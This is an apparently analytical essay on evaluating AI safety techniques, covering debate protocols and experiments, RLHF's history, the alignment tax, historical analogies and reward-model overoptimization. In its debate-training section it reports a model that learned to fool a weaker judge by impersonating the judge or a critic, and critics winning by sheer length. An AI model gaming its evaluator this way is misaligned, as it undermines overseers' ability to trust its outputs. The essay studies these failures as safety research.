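Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proposed the first repair in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They proved that an honest debater doing a polynomial amount of work can beat a dishonest one with unlimited computing power, with only a fixed number of human judgements. But the debaters must write out the complete argument in steps a human could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this can be infeasible even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

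*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) drops this requirement by changing Bob's job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. If Alice has hidden an error so well that she can't find it herself, Bob can give cautious probabilities and she will do no better than chance at correcting them.

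The protocol works only for stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the subclaims do not overturn the conclusion. An honest Alice with a correct but unstable argument loses. The definition of stability in an early version of the paper caused an error in the main theorem, which was found and fixed by three researchers who later joined as coauthors. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In her view, the difficulty was always to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, which a protocol that rejects both does not do.

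Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, strengthened the guarantee and showed its limits. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are lies, and Bob catches one about a quarter of the time by checking a paper at random. If she says only 50 do, there may be just one lie, so the rules let Bob object that her argument is too sensitive. When arguments are five levels deep, Bob's chance of catching her falls to about 1 in 1,000, and he needs a few thousand debates to be confident. That is still far less work than checking all 9.5 billion claims at the bottom of the tree. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better.

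Debate may not always need a second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful. They prove that a judge can check a single system instead when a few wrong human judgements would not change the answer. The repaired version of debate works under a similar condition, so some of debate's promise may come from the robustness of the argument rather than the contest between the debaters.

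### Whether debate helps judges

The newest experiment with human judges is among the most encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5. When a single AI argued for one side, a method called consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

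However, 57.6 percent is not far above chance, and the debate group started lower than the consultancy group. Pooling several people's votes and weighting them by confidence raised the figure to 65.3 percent. Debate's effect varied among AI judges. It improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but reduced that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

Carro and colleagues told their consultant which side to defend, so it often argued for something false. A harder comparison is open consultancy, in which the AI defends whatever answer it thinks is right. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), there was no known published test in which any scalable-oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model, and the new study doesn't provide one.

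Debate was meant for training, though, and the evidence there has improved. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its answers contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and later fell. When the same model also played a critic that won by persuading the judge that the answer was wrong, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and did not fall afterward. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers.

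In early runs, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, which persuaded the judge, so the researchers had to limit it to 150 words. They think that without a limit like this, debate training leads to hacking the judge by default. This is a problem for the claim that lies are harder to tell than to refute, because a critic could win by length even when the answer was right.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models to play prover-estimator debate and reported that the players exploited weaknesses or stopped being informative. This is weak evidence against the protocol because the model had only a billion parameters and, in the runs without training, sometimes failed to give a valid probability.

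Much of debate's benefit may come from a single critique, which is its least novel part. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on programming and logic problems. In three pairs, a critic improved the judge's labels by 7 to 16 points on a measure that balances both kinds of error, and in the other two it made no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what it said. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from one critique. However, Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped when they weakened the judge.

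Older results are consistent with this. In the studies Carro and colleagues review, short debates about reading passages did not help judges in 2022. Debate did better from 2023 on, in experiments where the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge, but the debaters may have helped only by finding quotations.

Novelty was therefore a poor guide to which technique would be useful first. Developers made RLHF, the older idea, a standard part of chatbot training within a few years. Debate, the newer idea, was clearly formulated in 2018, but Kenton and colleagues describe their 2026 result as the first evidence that this kind of training reduces reward hacking. Debate could still prove more valuable, since RLHF was never designed for questions beyond the rater's ability.

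### Measuring novelty with citations

Two techniques are too few to show how novelty and usefulness go together. Researchers who study science have tried to measure something like novelty across millions of papers, using a disruption index. The thought behind it is that if a work replaces what came before, later papers will cite it without citing its sources. If a is the number of later papers that cite the work but not its sources, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only the sources, then

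D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

D runs from −1 to 1. Suppose six papers cite a work alone, two cite it with its sources and four cite only the sources. Then D = (6 − 2)/12 = 0.33. If instead one paper cites the work alone, seven cite it with its sources and four cite only the sources, then D = (1 − 7)/12 = −0.5, and the work looks like a development of earlier ideas.

Michael Park and colleagues applied the index to about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, first in the preprint *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021) and then in *Nature* in 2023. They counted citations in the five years after publication and found that average disruption had fallen steeply since the mid-twentieth century.

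Critics attributed the decline to flaws in the data. If a database lists no sources for an old paper, it can't show later papers citing those sources, so b and c are both zero and the paper scores exactly 1. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) removed the works with that score, and the decline in disruptiveness almost disappeared for papers and became notably smaller for patents.

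Other papers traced the decline to the formula. *Is disruption decreasing, or is it accelerating?* (2023) attributes most of it to exponential growth in publications and citations. In the example above, if 40 papers instead of four cite only the sources, D drops from 0.33 to 0.08, although the work's influence is the same. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) adds that citation habits have changed. If two of the six papers that cited only the work had longer reference lists and included one of its sources, D would be zero.

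Park and colleagues had already adjusted the index for some of these trends and still found a decline. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) defends the finding against the complaint about missing references. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) lists many other studies. One of these studies covered 463,000 physics papers with a measure that resists manipulation of reference counts, and found a decline from about the 1960s. The trend may well be real, though its size is doubtful.

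None of this helps much in judging a single technique. *A Mathematical Framework for Citation Disruption* (2023) found that most of its alternative measures also declined over time, but that they could correlate poorly with the original index for individual papers. A paper can also score as more disruptive because later papers fail to cite the work it built on. If papers about chatbots cite the 2017 experiments but not TAMER, the index will make RLHF look like a break with the past, which is the impression that annoyed the sceptic.

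### New ideas and new understanding

Some researchers care less about whether an idea is new than about what it explains. One of them, trying to define alignment research, began by noting that research is hard to classify by its effects. Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led to principles that cover all life, and a discovery about neural networks could be just as hard to confine to safety. The researcher therefore proposed a definition based on the research itself, in which work counts more as alignment research if it concerns a model's worst behaviour rather than its average behaviour, and if it seeks a scientific understanding of the model's cognition.

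The case for cognition draws on the history of psychology. Behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner studied how rewards and punishments shape what animals do and avoided talking about mental states. Noam Chomsky objected that stimulus and response couldn't explain how people understand sentences they have never heard, and field researchers found apes using tools and competing for power in ways that simple conditioning didn't explain. The researcher thinks machine learning is now where psychology was in the 1950s. Two models can behave alike for different reasons, so we can't tell from good behaviour in training what a model will do when circumstances change.

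This standard doesn't favour debate over RLHF as clearly as the sceptic did. Both reward a system for what it says without requiring anyone to know why it said it. A careful study of how a model represents deception would score higher than either, even if it used familiar methods.

One commenter preferred to define alignment research by its goal of making AI systems aligned. The researcher answered that readers often can't tell a scientist's motives from a paper, and that funders who went by motives would end up rewarding people for expressing the right beliefs. The researcher also thought that a prominent scientist who studies the inner workings of neural networks had done more for alignment than almost anyone, while another commenter called that scientist's work approximately irrelevant to alignment. If people in the field can disagree that much about a famous case, judging whether a technique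 improves our understanding is hardly safer than judging whether it is new.

Another reply was that understanding deep learning may not deserve such priority, because it might be better to build AI differently, on a theory people understood from the start. The researcher also agreed with a commenter that a direction's feasibility should affect how much it counts.

Whether a technique is feasible is one of several questions that its novelty doesn't settle. A patent examiner judges novelty by comparing an invention with what the public knew on a particular date, so later experiments can't change the answer. A funder in 2018 who had established only that debate was new would not have known what later research would find or what debate would still need. Researchers have since found a serious flaw in debate, repaired the flaw for some arguments, and used debate to train a model successfully on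 mathematics. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* still lists guarantees about exploration during training, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input among the things debate needs before it could solve outer alignment.

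## Crediting work that makes an old idea usable

A sound idea can take years to become usable, and the people who make it usable often add no new idea of their own. The WebGPT researcher on LessWrong thought such work was most of the challenge of RLHF, while the sceptic thought it didn't change the overall dynamics. Chemists, doctors and mine owners have had to settle similar disagreements, and they left records of how they divided the credit.

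### Two Nobel Prizes for ammonia

Crops need nitrogen, but most plants can't take it directly from the air. In the early 1900s farmers relied heavily on sodium nitrate from Chile, and experts expected the deposits to run out. Chemists hoped to make fertilizer from ammonia instead, by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The reaction runs in both directions and settles at a balance. At low temperatures it is too slow to be useful, and at high temperatures the balance leaves almost no ammonia. High pressure helps because four volumes of gas react to form two. Henry Le Chatelier was the first to suggest using high pressure, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch*, but he gave up after a laboratory explosion. Fritz Haber and his student Robert Le Rossignol took up the idea in 1908. Within a year they had a process that yielded about 15 percent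 ammonia at 175 atmospheres and 550°C, with osmium and uranium as catalysts.

Haber and Le Rossignol had therefore achieved what patent lawyers call reduction to practice, but they did not have a factory. The chemical company BASF assigned Carl Bosch to build one, and he found that hot hydrogen under pressure weakened steel until it could no longer hold the gas. *Award ceremony speech* (Palmær, 1931) describes his solution, a reactor made of two tubes, one inside the other. The reaction took place in the inner tube, surrounded by cold gas at the same pressure. The inner tube therefore had to withstand heat with almost no pressure difference across its wall, while the outer tube held the pressure and was exposed to little heat.

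BASF also needed cheap hydrogen and a better catalyst, since Haber's catalysts were unsuitable for a factory. The chemist Alwin Mittasch directed an exhaustive search that ended with a cheap mixture of iron, aluminium and potassium oxides (encyclopedia entry *Mittasch, Alwin*). The first plant opened at Oppau in 1913 and was making 40 tons of ammonia a day after a year, according to DPMA, the German patent office. Bosch (1932) said in *The development of the chemical high pressure method* that developing these processes had occupied hundreds of scientists.

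The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave Haber the chemistry prize for 1918 and Bosch half of the prize for 1931. Its speakers described the two men's contributions very differently. Ekstrand (1920), in *Award ceremony speech*, told Haber that he was "the first to provide the industrial solution", and mentioned Bosch only as the man who guided development at the factory. Eleven years later Palmær told Bosch that a "mighty chasm" had separated Haber's science from industry and that Bosch had bridged it. Each speaker had a reason to overstate the role of the man he was honouring. Palmær's version is more convincing because he named the problems that Haber's apparatus had left unsolved.

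Palmær also explained why no earlier chemistry prize had gone to work aimed directly at a technical improvement. Such improvements often came from several people working together, which made it hard to say who deserved the most credit. That is a practical problem for a prize committee, but it doesn't show that the work matters less. Anyone judging a safety technique can avoid the problem by crediting the work without deciding who contributed most.

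Bosch's factory version of Haber's process had no large cost advantage at first. Ekstrand reported the relative costs of making calcium nitrate as 100 for a Norwegian method that used electric power, 103 for Haber's and 117 for a third. The main advantage of Haber's process was that it could run almost anywhere, while the Norwegian method needed cheap hydroelectricity. By 1931 there were ammonia plants in 14 countries. A judge who looked only at cost would have missed this advantage and rated the two methods about equal.

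The process also worked long before anyone fully understood it. The Fritz Haber Institute's *Behind the scenes of ammonia synthesis* (2025) reports that it has remained largely unchanged for over a century, while researchers are still working out how the industrial catalyst works. Bosch and Mittasch achieved a great deal as technologists even where they could not have explained why their methods worked.

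### From a mould to a medicine

The discoverer of penicillin shared the 1945 Nobel Prize in medicine with the scientists who developed it. In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that bacteria had died around a spot of mould in one of his cultures. Broth in which he grew the mould stopped staphylococci from multiplying even when he diluted it 500 to 800 times, and it did little harm to white blood cells or mice. He tried it on infected wounds with moderate success. Louis Pasteur had already seen one microbe destroy another in 1877 and had hoped to use the effect against disease.

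Three years after Fleming's discovery, a group of biochemists tried to purify the active substance, penicillin, but it kept losing its effect. Liljestrand (1945), in *Award ceremony speech*, said penicillin would have remained little known and of no great practical importance if Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues at Oxford had not taken it up. They found that penicillin dissolves more easily in certain organic solvents when acidic and in water when neutralized. They left many impurities behind by moving it from one liquid to the other at low temperature. Their colleague Norman Heatley devised a way to measure each batch's strength. Without it, they could hardly have known whether a purification step had helped.

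The Oxford group believed its best powder was nearly pure. It contained 40 to 50 units of activity per milligram, but pure penicillin turned out to contain about 1,650, so the powder was only 2 or 3 percent penicillin. Even so, over 90 percent of the infected mice that received it recovered, while all the untreated ones died. The group's first human trials, published in 1941, had promising results, but doctors stopped some treatments early because they ran out of the drug. Researchers in the United States then improved the purification and made large quantities available.

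The Dominion's *Nobel Prize Awards* (1945), a New Zealand newspaper report on the award, stated that the prize-givers recognized Fleming as the real discoverer and praised Chain and Florey for exploiting the discovery. That distinction seems right, though all three shared the prize. Liljestrand named eight more Oxford workers, including Heatley, none of whom received a share. As with ammonia, the prize is better evidence that development mattered than of how much each person contributed.

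### A monthly record of steam engines

Neither prize committee could measure how much of the benefit came from the original idea. The owners of tin and copper mines in Cornwall came closer to doing so. They pumped water out of their mines with steam engines that burned coal shipped from Wales, so they cared about fuel use. They measured an engine by its duty, the number of pounds of water it raised one foot per bushel of coal. From 1811 they paid for monthly reports that listed each participating engine's duty, design, and engineer.

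The early engines filled a cylinder with steam and then sprayed in cold water to condense it, which left a partial vacuum that pulled the piston down. William Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844) puts their average duty in Cornwall at about 7 million. John Smeaton's careful redesign raised the average for this type of engine to about 10 million. James Watt then condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder no longer had to cool and reheat at every stroke. In the table, the eighteenth-century figures come from Pole and the later ones from the monthly reports.

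| Engines | Average duty, millions | Best engine, millions |
|---|---|---|
| Before Smeaton | about 7 | |
| Smeaton's, 1770s | about 10 | |
| Watt's, 1790s | 19.6 (1793) | 27 (1798) |
| Reported in 1813 | 19.5 | 26.4 |
| Reported in 1820 | 28.7 | 41.3 |
| Reported in 1828 | 37.1 | 76.8 |
| Reported in 1835 | 47.8 | 91.7 |
| Reported in 1838 | 48.7 | 84.2 |

Watt examined the best engine of 1798 and reportedly said that no further improvement could be expected. Forty years later, the average engine in the reports performed nearly twice as well.

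Whether Watt's invention or the later improvements contributed more to engine efficiency depends on how the gain is measured. Watt's engines multiplied the average duty of the early engines (the pounds of water raised one foot per bushel of coal) by about 2.8, and the improvements between 1813 and 1838 multiplied it again by 2.5, so the two contributions were about equal by this measure. In duty added, the later work was far ahead, with 29 million against Watt's 13 million. But mine owners paid for coal, and Watt's invention saved more of it. Raising 100 million pounds of water by one foot took about 14.3 bushels with the early engines, 5.1 with Watt's and 2.1 in 1838, so Watt's invention saved about 9 bushels and all the later improvements saved 3.

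Nuvolari (2004), in *The Making of Steam Power Technology*, reports that contemporaries thought the method overstated the water raised by 4 to 10 percent. The reports also covered only about half of Cornwall's known pumping engines in 1834 and favoured large ones, which tended to be more efficient. These biases are too small to account for the growth at the best mines, but they make the county's average look better than it was. Cornish Mining's *Engines and Steam Technologies* puts the fuel saving from Watt's engine at about 75 percent. That would mean a duty of 28 million, which matches Watt's best engine, but the averages imply a saving of about 64 percent.

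It is also fair to ask whether the later gains really came from small improvements, because Cornish engineers had adopted high-pressure steam. They let a little of it into the cylinder and then left it to expand, an idea that Watt had patented in 1782 but couldn't use to much effect at low pressure. Nuvolari reports a rough calculation by the historian Donald Cardwell that separates the two sources of improvement. The highest possible efficiency of a heat engine is

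(T₁ − T₂) / T₁

where T₁ is the temperature of the steam and T₂ that of the condenser, both in kelvin. For Watt's steam at 100°C and a condenser at 15°C, this gives 22.8 percent. For an engine that ran at about 148°C in a famous trial in 1835, it gives 31.5 percent, an improvement of about 40 percent. But in the trial that engine reached a duty of 125 million, more than four times the best of Watt's. Cardwell concluded that higher pressure played a fairly minor part. The calculation compares ideal engines and a single exceptional trial, so it can't give exact shares. It does suggest that insulation, better valves, stronger parts and better proportions together did more than the one change that looks like a new principle.

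Publication probably helped these details accumulate. One of Watt's engines, at the Stray Park mine, doubled its duty from 16 to 32 million within three years of entering the reports. In *Data for engineering design*, Nuvolari argues that Cornish engineers could see which designs worked and copy them, since they had largely stopped taking out patents. Cornwall accounted for about 9 percent of British steam patents before 1813 and under 1 percent from then until 1852, while its engines led the country.

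### RLHF's engineering record

RLHF's developers also began with existing parts. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind set out to make learning from human comparisons work with deep neural networks. They tested their method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. A person compared pairs of one- or two-second clips while the system practised, and the researchers chose new pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed.

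On the robot tasks, the system did nearly as well with about 700 human comparisons as it did when it trained on the true score. On Atari, with 5,500 comparisons, it fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning on several games. It did better than one standard algorithm on the racing game Enduro, apparently because people rewarded it for progress towards passing other cars before it had managed to pass any. The backflip that came up on LessWrong took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

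Human feedback covered less than 1 percent of the system's experience. This was the main advance on earlier preference learning, because a person can't score millions of moves.

Applying the idea to language brought different problems. In 2019, OpenAI researchers used 60,000 comparisons to train a model to summarize articles, but it learned mostly to copy sentences, partly because raters had favored copying as an easy sign of accuracy. In 2020, a second OpenAI team worked more closely with its raters and checked how often they agreed with the researchers. People preferred its model's summaries to the human-written ones in the dataset. The improvement came largely from better data and larger models.

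InstructGPT followed in 2022. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's attempts. They ranked four to nine answers for each of some 33,000 prompts, so OpenAI got between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons from each prompt a contractor read. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

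The comparison between the two sizes is striking but a little unfair, because the small model had learned from example answers as well as from RLHF, while GPT-3 had learned only to continue text. At equal size, raters preferred InstructGPT about 85 percent of the time, but about 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included some worked examples, so better prompting could close part of the gap. On tasks that supplied the facts, InstructGPT invented information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. But it was no less biased, and when users asked for toxic text, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3.

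By 2023 developers were using RLHF on GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2, and Meta had collected over a million comparisons for Llama 2. Human comparisons have since become one part of post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after its first training on text. Some developers now fit the model to preferences without a separate reward model, or have another AI system judge the answers, as Kenton and colleagues did in their debate experiment. DeepSeek's R1, published in January 2025, learned to reason largely from automatic checks on mathematics and programming answers, and a later stage added reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

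Much of what engineers built for RLHF carried over to these methods, because training a large language model by reinforcement learning is similar work wherever the reward comes from. Chemists likewise found new uses for Bosch's equipment. Within two decades they were using high-pressure methods to make methanol and, with a process Friedrich Bergius had developed independently, to turn coal into motor fuel.

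### The alignment tax

A safety technique that works perfectly in a laboratory protects nobody if developers don't use it. The alignment tax is what a developer gives up by using a safe method instead of the best unsafe one. The loss may be in performance, in money, or in time if the safe model takes longer to finish.

OpenAI ran into an alignment tax with InstructGPT. After RLHF, the model did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. The researchers reduced the drop in performance by mixing some of the original text training into the reinforcement learning, though they did not eliminate it on every test. The fix gave developers less reason to prefer a model without RLHF, even though it contained no new idea about human values.

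The steam engine shows how such a cost affects adoption. High-pressure engines used less coal but cost more to buy, and factory owners in Lancashire, where coal was cheap, kept Watt's low-pressure design for decades. Nuvolari calculates the price of coal at which the new engine pays for itself:

p = ΔK / (ΔC × H)

where ΔK is the extra yearly cost of the engine per unit of horsepower, ΔC the coal it saves per horsepower-hour, and H the hours it runs in a year. In 1841 a good high-pressure factory engine cost about 18 shillings more a year for each horsepower and burned 5 pounds of coal an hour instead of 14. At 3,800 hours a year it saved about 15 tons, so it paid for itself if coal cost little more than a shilling a ton. Even poor coal at the pithead cost more than twice that. An earlier estimate for about 1835 had put the break-even price at 12 shillings, more than coal cost in Lancashire.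 Nuvolari thinks that estimate was too high, but by the 1840s there was no longer any doubt that the engine was worth buying.

The calculation is harder for AI safety, because the buyer of an engine keeps the savings, whereas much of the benefit of a safe model goes to other people. Suppose a technique would prevent $100 million of expected harm, of which only $5 million would fall on the developer. If the technique costs $20 million, a developer that considers only its own costs and benefits won't use it. It still won't if engineers cut the cost to $6 million, but it will if they then cut it to $4 million. All of the visible benefit appears after the last $2 million of savings, although the first $14 million was just as necessary.

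Adoption alone is too crude a test of progress, because a technique that nobody uses may still have come much closer to being used. People other than engineers can also make a developer willing to adopt a technique. For example, a law that made the developer liable for $25 million of the harm would have led it to adopt the technique at the original price.

RLHF had a low alignment tax, and companies also had commercial reasons to adopt it. Its rapid spread is therefore poor evidence about safety, because a company will adopt a method that pleases customers whether or not it makes the model safer. Lowering the alignment tax makes a technique more valuable only to the extent that the technique works.

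### When the underlying problem stays the same

Bosch worked out how to make ammonia in quantity, and Florey and Chain helped do the same for penicillin. In both cases the underlying principle was already good enough. Bosch did not change the balance between nitrogen, hydrogen and ammonia, which follows the same law in a factory as in Haber's laboratory, and Florey and Chain did not make penicillin any deadlier to bacteria. The sceptic's complaint about unchanged dynamics would have been accurate about ammonia, but badly misleading.

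The complaint would have been right about Smeaton's engines. They were among the best of their kind, but each stroke still cooled the cylinder and wasted steam reheating it. Better workmanship could reduce that waste but not eliminate it. In about 1778 Smeaton tested two of Watt's engines, concluded that they did twice as much work as his own for the same amount of coal, and asked permission to fit Watt's condenser to his engines. Haber's early experiments were similarly limited. In 1904 he worked at about 1,000°C and normal pressure, where a better furnace would have gained him almost nothing because the chemical equilibrium allowed only traces of ammonia.

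With more and purer penicillin, doctors could cure more cases of pneumonia and blood poisoning. They still could not cure tuberculosis or typhoid, because the bacteria that cause those diseases can grow in moderate amounts of the drug, as Fleming had seen in his cultures. A critic in 1941 would have been right to say that mass production would never help with tuberculosis, but wrong to call it pointless.

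So a judge has to ask what is causing the present failures, and whether more engineering of the same sort can affect that cause. Some of RLHF's failures came from hurried raters, vague instructions and too few comparisons, and WebGPT's rater manual and ten-minute comparisons were a sensible response. Other failures occur because the rater can't tell a good answer from a bad one, however long they look. More comparisons don't remove that cause, so the sceptic's complaint is strong for tasks of that kind. Debate and other methods that help the rater judge are meant to address it, much as the separate condenser addressed a source of waste that Smeaton's improvements to the steam engine had left in place.

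Critics also need good evidence that a limit exists. In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer used the accepted theory of heat to calculate that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. He concluded that the Cornish reports, which averaged 48.7 million that year, must be exaggerated. The theory of heat he used was wrong, whereas the theory of chemical equilibrium that ruled out Haber's first approach was correct and had been checked by experiment. The argument that human feedback must fail on very capable systems is between the two. It gives a plausible cause, but nobody has used it to work out how capable a system must be before the failure begins.

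Cornish engineers eventually met a limit that was mostly mechanical. By the 1840s the sudden entry of high-pressure steam was shaking their engines and pumps to pieces. A local newspaper complained that saving coal by pushing duty above 70 million cost too much in breakages. Engineers accepted lower duty for the sake of reliability, and average duty fell. Work on an established design often reaches a point where further gains aren't worth the trouble they cause, so a long record of improvement is weak evidence that the improvement will continue.

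### Signs of a threshold

Small gains matter most when they make something newly possible. A good sign of this is a change in what holds users back. In 1941 doctors stopped treating patients because they had run out of penicillin, and a few years later their main problem was that some bacteria resisted it. Before 2017 preference learning needed too much human feedback to be used beyond small problems. Now developers can collect enough comparisons, and they worry about whether raters can judge the answers. RLHF therefore counts as real progress, even though the next obstacle may be much larger.

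Adoption is more informative when conditions discourage it. Cornish mines had expensive coal, so their use of high-pressure engines was little guide to what a Lancashire mill should do. The engine became practical more widely once it paid for itself even where coal was nearly free. The equivalent for a safety technique would be use by a developer that gains no customers from it and has competitors who leave it out. RLHF can't easily pass this test because it is good for business everywhere. An expensive method of inspecting models could pass, and its adoption would be better evidence that engineers had lowered the alignment tax.

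Another sign that work has crossed a threshold may be that other people can now attempt research they couldn't before. Christiano later described RLHF as a basic solution meant to make it easier to work on harder alignment problems, and researchers did go on to train models with debate. Almost any tool might help somebody eventually, so this sign should count only once someone has run an experiment that needed the earlier work.

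The strictest sign that an old idea has become usable is that it meets a level of performance the user set in advance. In the 1830s the managers of a London waterworks doubted the Cornish reports, even after their engineer, Thomas Wicksteed, went to Cornwall to study the engines. They agreed to install one in 1838 on condition that it reached a duty of 90 million over twelve consecutive months, with a financial penalty if it fell short. Nobody had to decide whether the engine contained a new idea, or whether Cornish engineers deserved more credit than Watt. A company that wants to rely on a safety technique could write a similar condition, naming the task, how long the model will work unsupervised, and the rate of serious failures that would count as a breach.

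## Measuring how much optimization a technique withstands

The London waterworks could require a pumping engine to meet a performance condition because engineers already agreed on how to measure its duty, the work it did per unit of coal. To set a similar condition for a reward model, researchers need a unit for optimization pressure and a way to tell when real results start to get worse.

### A unit for optimization pressure

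The usual unit comes from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a model's outputs have moved from where they started. If the original model gives answer x with probability Q(x) and the optimized model gives it with probability P(x), the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

With natural logarithms, the result is in nats. Suppose a model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" the other half, and training raises "yes" to 90 percent. The divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats.

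Training is an expensive way to apply pressure, so researchers often use best-of-n sampling instead. The model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the researchers keep the one with the highest score. Its divergence from the original model has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This comes from ranking all the model's possible answers by score and giving each a position u between 0 (the worst) and 1 (the best). A single sampled answer is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. The best of n answers lands at u with density nuⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 must fall below it. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density, which is log n + (n − 1) × the average of log u. For the best of n answers, the average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

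Best-of-10 therefore comes to 1.4 nats, best-of-100 to 3.6, and best-of-1,000 to 5.9. Selection concentrates on a very small part of the reward model's range. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that with n = 64, about half of the selected answers come from the top 1 percent of scores. A reward model could rank ordinary answers very well and still fail on these top-scoring ones.

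The formula is exact only if no two answers tie. If a model gives the same answer every time, picking the best of 1,000 changes nothing, so the true divergence is 0.

### The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted

Human judgements are too expensive for the many measurements needed to plot a curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and measured how the gold reward changed. They scaled the gold reward so that the language model averages 0 before optimization and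 one unit is a standard deviation of gold scores.

The gold reward rose, levelled off and fell, while the proxy's own score went on rising. This is overoptimization. With d = √KL, the curves that fitted best were

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α reflects how quickly the gold reward rises, and β reflects how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both depend on the reward model and the optimization method.

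Some formula can be fitted to almost any hump-shaped curve after the fact, so the best evidence for the first formula is a successful prediction. Gao and colleagues chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the gold rewards well. The second formula has a known flaw near the start, where its slope is infinite.

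The clean curves are averages over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge". Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, which had almost four times the proxy score but a gold model score below the starting average.

Each formula has a single peak, which is where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so

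d* = α/(2β), with a gold reward of α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so

d* = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold reward of βd*

A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β), the location of the best-of-n peak, as the maximum score. Because the second formula contains an exponential, a small error in the fit causes a large error in the peak's location, and therefore in the estimated tolerance. For example, if α/β rises from 2 to 2.2, the peak moves from about 7.4 nats to 11.

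### Which number measures the progress

Imagine a reward model with α = 0.6 and β = 0.15, and a new technique that lowers β to 0.10 and leaves α alone. Gao and colleagues saw a change of roughly this kind in reinforcement learning, where larger reward models had a lower β and almost the same α. Under best-of-n, the gold rewards would be:

| KL, nats | n, roughly | Gold reward at β = 0.15 | Gold reward at β = 0.10 |
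|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 147 | **0.60** | 0.80 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.45 | **0.90** |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 0.80 |

The old reward model reaches its peak gold reward of 0.6 at 4 nats, and the new one reaches its peak of 0.9 at 9 nats. Tolerance has risen by 125 percent measured in nats, by 50 percent measured in d, and about 150-fold measured in answers sampled. The peak gold reward has risen by 50 percent.

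The LessWrong defender's claim that RLHF withstands more optimization than earlier reward functions was about where the peak occurs. That is a poor measure on its own because a bad reward model can also peak late. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.05, the peak is also at 9 nats, but its height is only 0.45, less than the old reward model achieved at 4 nats. A reward model that scored answers at random would be useless, yet by this measure it would withstand unlimited optimization, because optimizing against it would never make the answers worse.

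The height of the peak is the better measure when developers control the optimization pressure, since they can stop at the peak once they have found it. But it doesn't account for how many samples it takes to get there. A developer who can generate 147 answers per prompt gains 0.2 from the new technique, and the last 0.1 takes 150 times as many samples.

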